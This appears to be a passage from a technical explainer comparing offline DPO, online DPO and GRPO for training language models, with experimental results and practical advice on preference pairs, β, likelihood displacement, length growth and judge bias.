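The chat experiments give a cleaner comparison because every run kept the original reference model and every DPO run used the same β. The prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and training lasted up to 1,500 updates. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses. They used two versions of GPT-4 as judges:

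| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

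Fresh responses mattered more here than in mathematics. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO gained 7.4 points and online DPO gained 30.8.

Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns, but the winner on Arena-Hard depends on the judge. Online DPO scored 5.1 points higher with GPT-4-1106 as judge, while GRPO scored 3.9 points higher with GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, but because the judges disagree, the results are weak evidence for either loss.

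Chat training also needed more frequent refreshes. The team found s = 100 too unstable with its chat settings, so the table stops at s = 10. With only 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, the policy went through the whole dataset in about 32 updates, so at s = 100 it would have seen each stored pair about three times.

### Training on one task and testing on the other

Skill at one task didn't carry over well to the other. Lanchantin and colleagues trained online DPO on mathematics, on chat, and on both, in different orders. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

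| Training prompts | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. It had the same effect on a model already trained on mathematics, erasing the earlier gain. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in every batch kept nearly all of the improvement in both areas.

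The chat scores are harder to interpret. The model trained on mathematics and then chat has the highest AlpacaEval score, but it had 100,000 chat training prompts, compared with 1,000 for the chat-only model. Training on chat and then mathematics gives a fairer test because the second stage added no chat prompts. AlpacaEval still rose from 62.8 to 71.9. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain mathematics and programming questions, for which a reward model alone is a poor guide.

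### Entropy, length and stability

The policy's next-token entropy fell sharply under both losses during training on mathematics, and fell less during chat training. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a low value means it writes nearly the same thing every time. The only mathematics run without a visible fall was offline DPO, but entropy there was measured on stored responses rather than the current policy's, so the measurement could have missed a fall. The team added an entropy bonus to the DPO objective at several strengths but couldn't keep entropy stable.

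Chen and colleagues offer a possible reason why fresh data can narrow a policy. They prove that, for IPO, if a few good responses compete with one another and beat a long tail of bad ones, sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gaps among the good responses. A policy that generates its own training data samples more from the top as it improves.

In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model scored long responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their final checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this effect. In mathematics, the starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones. Some online DPO runs collapsed into very short answers and lost accuracy, mainly when the reference model stayed fixed. In stable runs, answers gradually got longer.

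The collapse is surprising because, in theory, a fixed reference model restrains the policy and a moving one lets it drift. Over runs of this length, however, moving the reference made online DPO more stable on mathematics. DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly, which the team reduced by raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser that stops it from magnifying tiny gradients.

### Comparisons by other teams

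All of Meta's results come from one 8-billion-parameter model that wrote at most 2,048 tokens per response, much less than a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 can write. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) extends the chat comparison to models that reason by writing out a plan before answering. A reward model scores the answer. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 real user prompts with PPO, with GRPO, and with DPO on freshly sampled pairs.

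Online DPO had a slight lead in most of Meta's chat tests, but Bhaskar and colleagues got the best overall results with GRPO. They found that adding reasoning helped under all three algorithms they tested. With GRPO, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0. They also found that models trained to reason about mathematics did poorly on chat, which agrees with Meta's cross-task result.

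GRPO has a much larger lead in Li's experiments. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using the same code for every algorithm. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model's score rose from 31.2% to 58.0% with GRPO and to 49.1% with DPO. Li sees this as partly contradicting the claim that the two methods are equivalent. But DPO learned from stored pairs while GRPO sampled new answers, so the 8.9-point gap reflects differences in both the loss and the data.

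The gap may also have more to do with formatting than with reasoning. On MATH, a harder test, five methods including GRPO scored within 0.54 points of one another when applied to the same 1.5-billion-parameter models. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters most when the score depends on the format of the answer. Format made a large difference to the 3-billion-parameter model's score before training, which was 62.9% with a lenient marker and 10.7% with the strict one.

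Li's other runs test the loss more directly. In 100 runs, five for each of 20 losses from the DPO family, no variant significantly beat the original, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse. Li estimates that changing the loss makes a difference of about one point, compared with about nine for training online. The estimate for the loss applies only within the DPO family. Two variants of GRPO, also online, scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, compared with 58.0% for standard GRPO at the same model size, so a bad loss can lead to poor results even with fresh data.

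A similar mismatch in the data affects *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which covers Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. DPO trained on 1,200 ready-made pairs, while GRPO compared answers the model generated. Both used the same settings at every model size, which may have suited one method better than the other.

For long reasoning, *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) argues for repeated rounds of Step-DPO, a version of DPO that learns from individual reasoning steps. It objects to GRPO because a single reward at the end of a long response can't show where the mistake was, and because generating many complete responses takes a lot of memory and computing. The first objection applies equally to ordinary DPO on whole responses, so it is an argument for feedback on individual steps, not for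 DPO's loss.

### Pairs made by a checker

In 2024, Pang and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO on answers that a checker had marked to improve step-by-step reasoning, a method called iterative reasoning preference optimisation. Semi-online DPO works the same way but updates the model that generates the answers more often.

A model's score on checked answers can rise without its reasoning improving. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model with DPO on GSM8K and counted an answer as successful only if it followed a formatting rule and met the task's other requirements. The share of successful answers rose from 30.2% to 64.7%, while the share with the right format rose from 42% to 98%. Among correctly formatted answers, the success rate fell from about 72% to 66%. This suggests that most of the improvement was in formatting. It doesn't show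 that the model got worse at arithmetic, because the correctly formatted answers before training may have come from easier problems.

The same experiment shows how training can make a good checker appear to fail. Cieślak and Łubiński also had a learned network that judged the format. Before training, it ranked a successful answer above a failed one 92% of the time. After training, this fell to 51%, which is no better than chance. The network could still spot badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but these had dropped from 84% of failures to 4%, and it was never meant to detect wrong answers in the right format.

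The new policy's responses contain almost no formatting mistakes, so a developer who retrained the checker on those responses could make it worse. The authors recommend testing each part of a checker on the mistakes it should catch, and keeping old examples of those mistakes for retraining.

### One pair or the whole group

Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over all pairs of correct and incorrect responses to each prompt, to give DPO the same comparisons that GRPO makes implicitly. This made no substantial difference on mathematics, and neither did adding a GRPO term to the loss.

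Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, got better results from groups. In their offline experiments, a pool of 16 models supplied the candidate responses, and a reward model sorted them into equal sets of good and bad ones. The groups had 16 responses for the two smaller models and eight for the largest. The table gives average scores across tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and instruction following:

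| Model | Before | One random pair | Best against worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

Leng and colleagues' conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs holds for the two larger models but not for Gemma, where none of the four group losses they tried beat a random pair on this average. For the larger models, pairing the best response with the worst gave more than half of the benefit of using groups. The 7-billion-parameter result may overstate the rest of that benefit, since the team tried four values of β for the group losses and reported only one for the best-against-worst pairs.

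In an online test on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, training with the group losses gave average scores of 46.6% to 47.6%, compared with 45.7% for training with a single random pair. The main experiments didn't include GRPO.

The argument for using groups is that they reduce noise in the gradient. Averaging the DPO loss over all pairs gives the same expected gradient as picking one pair at random, but without the variation that comes from the choice of pair. The gain should therefore run out once the group is large enough, and scores for the 7-billion-parameter model did level off after improving up to eight responses. Meta's GRPO runs followed the same pattern, reaching 55.7% on Math500 with groups of four, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

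A group loss would normally require holding every response's intermediate calculations in memory at once. Leng and colleagues avoid this by first computing how strongly the loss pushes each response's probability up or down. They then treat these numbers as fixed weights and process the responses separately.

The two teams also disagree about adding a common term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, as SFT does. Leng and colleagues found it essential. Without the term, Gemma's average fell from 27.9 to 24.1 with single pairs and to 17.5 with all pairs over a full run at β = 2. With it, the average rose to 31.3 and 30.2, respectively. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit, which they attribute to their chosen responses hardly losing probability during training.

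Likelihood displacement could account for the disagreement. In Leng and colleagues' offline runs, the chosen responses came from other models and became much less likely without the extra term. But the term also raised the single-pair average from 43.5% to 45.7% in their online runs, where the policy wrote its own responses, so the source of the data can't be the whole explanation. The teams also used different models, and Leng and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length.

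### Why fresh data help: coverage

One explanation for the gap between offline and online training is that stored pairs stop covering the responses the policy writes as it changes. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a 1% chance under the starting policy. If a developer samples two responses independently, only about 2% of pairs will compare the best response with a different one. Once training raises its probability to 20%, 32% of newly sampled pairs will do so, and at a probability of 50%, half will. Each round of training therefore makes the next batch of comparisons more informative.

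Checkable problems work in a similar way. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of including a correct answer. An offline developer who gets no correct answer never gets a pair for that problem. An online developer tries again later, and if the pass rate has risen to 20% by then, the chance is 83%.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a theorem in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They measure coverage by how much the sampled responses vary in the features that matter under π*, the ideal policy. If each batch is large enough, training on it brings the policy into a region around π* where coverage is better, so the error shrinks by a constant factor with each new batch. An offline learner, in the worst case, needs four times as many comparisons to halve the error in the policy's parameters.

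The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that labels come from the true preferences, and that the policy belongs to a simple family that contains π*. It gives no guarantee for small batches. Kim and colleagues report that DPO on fresh responses also outperformed DPO on old ones in language-model experiments, with steady gains from round to round.

Their analysis also shows that the policy doesn't have to generate every response. They design a sampler that combines on-policy responses with others chosen in advance for variety, and prove that it needs only two rounds. A well-chosen fixed dataset can therefore provide much of the benefit of repeated sampling, at least in this simplified setting.

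Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a result that seems to point the other way. When comparisons are sampled only from the reference model, the expected loss from picking the wrong response as best shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the best response to each prompt beats the others by at least a fixed margin.

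Kim and colleagues ask how quickly a learner recovers all of π*, with the right probability for every response, while Kang asks only whether the learned reward ranks the right response first. Offline data may be enough for a developer who generates many candidates and picks the one with the highest reward, but a developer who samples a single response also needs the policy's probabilities to be right. An exponential rate can also be slow in practice if the reference model rarely produces the best response, because few comparisons will then include that response.

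When the set of possible responses is small and fixed, sampling new ones adds nothing. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, Chowdhury and Esfahani (2026) trained networks to pick one of up to 40 pre-written explanations for a recommendation, with a known score for every candidate. DPO beat GRPO, but it learned from up to 80 pairs at a time, while their version of GRPO sampled one candidate per step. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using all the available labels than for preferring DPO's loss to GRPO's. The networks had about a million parameters and did not generate text.

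### Why fresh data help: judging is easier than writing

Fresh responses help even when the reward model that scores them was trained on the same stored preferences. Its scores add no new information about what people want, and coverage alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Swamy and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on Reddit summaries with two models of the Pythia family. They trained the policy and the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint on the same human preferences. In the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the DPO loss to the best and the worst. The hyperparameters were the same as in the offline runs. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries:

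| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because offline DPO and online DPO from the SFT model took the same number of steps. A second pass over the stored pairs brought the smaller model only to 52.2%.

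The team favours the explanation that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. Once the reward model has learned to judge, online training searches only for policies that it scores highly. Offline DPO has to search directly among all the policies that fit the stored pairs, including many that fit them for the wrong reasons.

Several other explanations did worse in experiments. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making optimisation easier. Online DPO still improved on the offline policy when all the preference pairs came from the SFT model, which counts against the idea that reward models owe their advantage to a wider range of training data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which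 fits the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

Swamy and colleagues tested in two ways whether online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. They first cut the summaries to two words, which made them very simple to write, and online DPO beat offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows a particular human-written one. Judging by that score requires the human-written summary, and copying that summary would earn a perfect score, so judging is no easier than writing. In this test, online DPO did no better than offline DPO.

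The two-word test doesn't rule out coverage as the explanation, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones and stored pairs cover them better. The ROUGE-L test is harder to explain by coverage alone. The online policy still trained on its own fresh summaries, but they didn't help, probably because the reward model couldn't score them accurately. This also fits Kim and colleagues' theorem, which assumes accurate labels for every new response.

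Meta's experiments show the limits of the argument about judging. Offline and online DPO used the same judge (the answer checker for mathematics and Athene-RM-8B for chat), and neither had to learn it from the stored pairs. The ease of learning a judge therefore can't explain why the online runs did better. In those runs, the judge scored responses from the policy as it improved, while in the offline runs it had scored only responses from the starting model.

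## Training a chat model on preference pairs

Online training needs a judge to score new responses throughout the run, but a team starting work on a chat model often has only a labelling budget and access to some existing models. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on stored, synthetic pairs because it is simple to implement and performs well.

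### Choosing what to compare and who judges

Preference pairs suit qualities that people can recognise by comparing two responses but can't easily write a test for, such as tone, helpfulness and the wording of a refusal. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, a program can count them more reliably than a judge can.

Preference data for refusals should include both dangerous requests, with the refusal as the chosen response, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, with the answer as the chosen response. If the data contain only the first kind, the policy can lower the loss by refusing more requests of every kind. Even with a large share of safety prompts, DPO may not improve safety. Safety prompts made up about a tenth of the preference data for the chat version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.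 *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO left the 7-billion-parameter chat model's safety score almost unchanged (89.5 before, 89.9 after) and lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 92.1 to 88.9.

A language model can supply labels much more cheaply than people can. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o rated responses to 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the same institute, for about $10,000, or four cents a prompt. The paper also cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. A developer can spend even less by skipping the AI judge and always marking the larger model's response as chosen. On one of the paper's datasets, this rule matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time, and training on either set of labels gave nearly the same average score.

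### Building the pairs

Advice on where the responses should come from has changed. Lambert says that Tülu 3 and other datasets from around November 2024 showed the value of including responses from the model being trained alongside those from other models. These pairs train the model directly on text it is likely to produce. According to 2025 work on delta learning, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than their source.

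To test this, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining pairs. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs, from the same starting point, raised it to 64.5.

A simpler experiment shows how a model can learn from responses worse than its own. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. SFT trains the model to copy the example, whereas DPO trains it to move in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, and these pairs contained no example of too many headings.

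Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. The direction from a worse teacher to a better one points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are poor. In high dimensions, the teachers' remaining errors rarely line up with the student's.

At full scale, training on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected) instead of Tülu 3's preference data raised the policy's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, whose responses came from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. But Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH, where the policy started at 31.2%, so some of the gain may have come from better examples. A version with Llama models gives cleaner evidence because Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than the policy on GSM8K, at 75.7% against 76.0%. Training the policy to prefer its responses to those of a 1B model still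 raised the policy's score to 81.5%.

Across 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, scores improved as the average quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Two of the datasets, which paired the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model, made the policy worse than before training. Both responses in these pairs were much better than anything the policy could write, and both became less likely during training.

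Olmo 3's pairs of Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) responses apply delta learning with a far larger gap. For the reasoning version, both models wrote out their reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses alone, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model:

| Test | Start | SFT on chosen | DPO | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B |
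|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 88.8 | 55.8 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 41.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 78.2 | 29.8 |
| AGI Eval (exams) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 90.2 | 59.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 15.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 11.2 |
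| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 14.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 62.3 |
| Average | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 83.2 | 35.1 |

SFT lowered every score. DPO raised seven of the ten scores but lowered IFEval by 4.5 points, more than SFT did. The SFT result is odd because Qwen3 32B was better than the policy on every test. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 32B's responses were worse than the ones the policy had already imitated, which came from other strong reasoning models and had been partly filtered for correctness.

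For the chat version, the team turned off the written-out reasoning and compared several sources of pairs. The average covers nine tests, including the two shown separately:

| Preference data | Average | BigBenchHard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
| Newer response models and GPT judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
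| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Both of the last two sources | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

Using better models to generate the responses didn't help by itself, probably because nearly all the candidates were now good, so the pairs had little contrast. Using deliberately worse responses as the rejected ones fixed this. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that judged pairs and size-based pairs complement each other, but BigBenchHard alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the combination's lead over size-based pairs.

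A developer can widen the gap and still use the policy's own responses. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of its 3B sibling, the 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. A reasonable recipe is to sample several responses from the policy, add some from weaker and stronger models, have a judge rank them, and discard pairs that are nearly tied. If a conversation has several turns, the two versions in a pair should differ only in the final response, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt, which DPO's derivation requires both responses to share.

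### Caching the reference model

Computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training halves peak memory use, according to Lambert. Each pair needs only two stored numbers, so 260,000 pairs take up about two megabytes.

The cached values are valid only if training formats, splits and truncates the text exactly as it was when the values were computed. If there is a mismatch, the loss on the first batch will differ from 0.693. New pairs or a new reference model require a new cache.

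### Setting β and the learning rate

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default, while every Olmo 3 model used 5. Both values are normal because they multiply different quantities. The original loss adds up the log-probability ratios of a response's tokens, and Olmo 3's length-normalised loss averages them:

h = β [ (1/|y⁺|) log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − (1/|y⁻|) log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ]

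Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training has raised the log-probability of tokens in the chosen response by an average of 0.02 and lowered that of tokens in the rejected one by an average of 0.03. The summed log-ratios are 4 and −6, so the original loss with β = 0.1 has a margin of 1. The averaged log-ratios differ by 0.05, so the length-normalised loss with β = 5 has a margin of 0.25.

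For two responses of n tokens each, a length-normalised β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 5/n, which is 0.1 for 50 tokens, 0.025 for 200 and 0.005 for 1,000. If a developer copies a β of 5 into code that sums log-probabilities, β will be 200 times too large for 200-token responses.

β has little effect on the first few updates. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so multiplying it by a constant barely changes the step, and every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5. A larger β matters later, because it makes the margin grow faster and so reduces the weight of correctly ranked pairs sooner.

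DPO needs a very low learning rate, and Lambert says it caught on only after developers discovered this. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model was trained with a DPO learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 80 times lower than in its SFT stage. The rate for the reasoning model of the same size was 8 × 10⁻⁸. Ettinger and colleagues kept β fixed and searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs. They trained for one pass over the data in batches of 128 pairs, raising the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then lowering it linearly.

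### Watching the run

The loss and the margin usually improve even in a bad run, so they are not enough to detect one. A developer should also plot the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, preferably on held-out pairs. The implicit rewards show the same changes, starting from zero.

The other measurements require the policy to generate new text. Every few hundred updates, it should answer a fixed set of held-out prompts. A judge compares its answers with the SFT model's, seeing each pair in both orders, and these comparisons give the held-out win rate. The same answers are used to measure the average length and the KL divergence.

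### Likelihood displacement

When likelihood displacement makes the chosen response less likely, the probability has to go somewhere, and the DPO loss doesn't control where. Suppose a model must answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the pair prefers "No" to "Never". Suppose also that the network represents these words by how negative they are: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is then towards less negative answers, and a large enough step that way gives the probabilities in the third column:

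| | Before | After | Another policy with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.935 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Both trained responses have become less likely and the opposite answer is now the most likely, but the loss has fallen by the same amount as in the last column, where training worked as intended.

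Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt with "No" preferred to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Because each run had one prompt and one-word responses, conflicts between training examples can't explain the result. They attribute it to how similarly the network represents the two responses, as in the example above.

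The effect can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when the only goal of training is to make it refuse. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, preferred refusals to compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO then cut the refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. On-policy sampling therefore isn't enough to prevent this when the policy keeps giving nearly the same response.

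To find the harmful pairs, the team developed a similarity score, CHES. For each response, add up the network's internal vectors at every token position, and call the totals H⁺ and H⁻. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is the inner product, which is large when the totals point the same way. Computing the score takes one pass over the data. On UltraFeedback, the subsets with the highest scores caused the largest falls in the probability of the chosen response, and in those with the lowest scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

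Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less. For safety data, a simple first step is to drop pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply.

Later work supports the SFT term as a remedy. *GroupDPO* found it essential, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that it largely suppressed the fall in a length-normalised run. However, the SFT term fits poorly with delta learning, because it pulls the policy towards the chosen responses even when they are worse than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues and the Olmo team both found that imitating such data lowered scores. Better-separated pairs avoid this conflict.

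Another approach is to change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, which produced less displacement than DPO when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 92,900 summarisation pairs. The difference grew during training.

Pushing down the rejected response often moves probability from nearly all the alternatives to the one the model already favoured most. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this "squeezing effect", and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

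Falling log-probabilities don't always mean a run has failed. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and they suspect this is common in general chat, where many replies are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the risk is greater in mathematics, where few responses are correct.

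A chosen reward that is falling on the plots can still be above its starting point of zero. In a vision-language model studied in *ACPO* (2026), the chosen implicit reward rose early in DPO training and then fell to about +2, while the rejected one reached −25. The paper calls this displacement, but at +2 the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model. The fall is most worrying when the chosen reward is well below zero and the win rate or refusal rate is also getting worse.

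### Growth in length

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and larger models tend to write them, so chosen responses are often longer whether a developer labels the pairs with a judge or by model size. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was longer by more than about 540 tokens. The policy learns this difference along with the others, so its answers get longer. Summing log-probabilities strengthens the effect, because the same small change per token produces a larger margin over a longer response.

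The main symptom is that the average response length rises on the fixed prompts. The raw win rate may rise with it, so the developer should also use a length-adjusted win rate.

Averaging log-probabilities addresses only the part of the problem that comes from the loss. Olmo 3 used the length-normalised loss, but its developers still had to filter the chat and multi-turn data so that the two responses in each pair differed by at most 100 tokens. This made the model's responses much shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics tests, where working through more steps helps. The developers accepted the lower scores because people who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise one.

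### Over-optimisation

With more training, the policy moves further from the reference model and can start to exaggerate whatever the labels reward. The 81 headings per response are an extreme case. β doesn't reliably prevent this because when one response in a pair is always preferred to the other, no finite margin minimises the loss (the IPO objection).

Over-optimisation shows up as a falling held-out win rate while the margin and the KL divergence keep rising. Different abilities can also peak at different times. In Olmo 3, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving. No stopping point was best for every test, so the team chose one by comparing overall results and trying the models by hand.

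The usual remedies are fewer pairs, a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint. An early checkpoint from a long run isn't equivalent to a short run, because its learning rate has not yet decayed. A developer comparing dataset sizes should therefore complete a separate training run for each size.

More preference data on a subject doesn't necessarily make a model better at it. Adding programming prompts to Olmo 3's preference pairs lowered its programming scores, perhaps because the two responses in each pair differed in ways that had little to do with correct code.

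### Judge bias

A model trained with DPO picks up the judge's biases along with its sound judgements. Judges such as GPT-4 favour longer responses. They also prefer text that resembles their own, so Lambert expects chosen responses to come slightly more often from OpenAI's models or from models with a similar style.

A judge's bias is hard to detect if the same judge, or a closely related model, also measures the win rate. Olmo 3's table contains a possible example. Replacing the OLMo 2 data with data from the newer response models and GPT judge raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.2 to 47.5 but lowered the average of the other eight tests from 58.1 to 56.4. AlpacaEval also uses a GPT judge, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that GPT judges favour. Or it may have become better at chat and worse at other tasks. The scores can't separate these explanations.

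A developer can check this by evaluating with a judge from a different company and asking people to compare a few hundred responses without knowing which model wrote them. If the two judges give conflicting results, as they did for online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard, the developer should rely on the human comparisons. Mixing judged pairs with size-based ones also makes the training data less dependent on a single judge.

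### Variants of the loss

SimPO removes the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by a set margin. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, which suits chat products that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage, also without a reference model. DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model, and Cal-DPO adjusts the scale of the implicit rewards for a similar purpose. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF alongside DPO. SLiC-HF adds an SFT term and stops pushing a pair apart once the gap in log-probability reaches a set size.

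Variants of DPO are useful when they solve a specific problem, such as feedback that doesn't come in pairs. Switching to one is a poor first response to a disappointing score. Li found no variant that significantly beat DPO, and Lambert thinks the choice among them matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### When stored pairs are no longer enough

Stored pairs make sense when the labels come from people, who can't rate new responses every few updates. They become a limitation when the held-out win rate has stopped improving at every learning rate and dataset size tried, and the policy's answers no longer resemble either response in the pairs. The rejected responses then show mistakes the policy no longer makes, so it learns little from more training on them.

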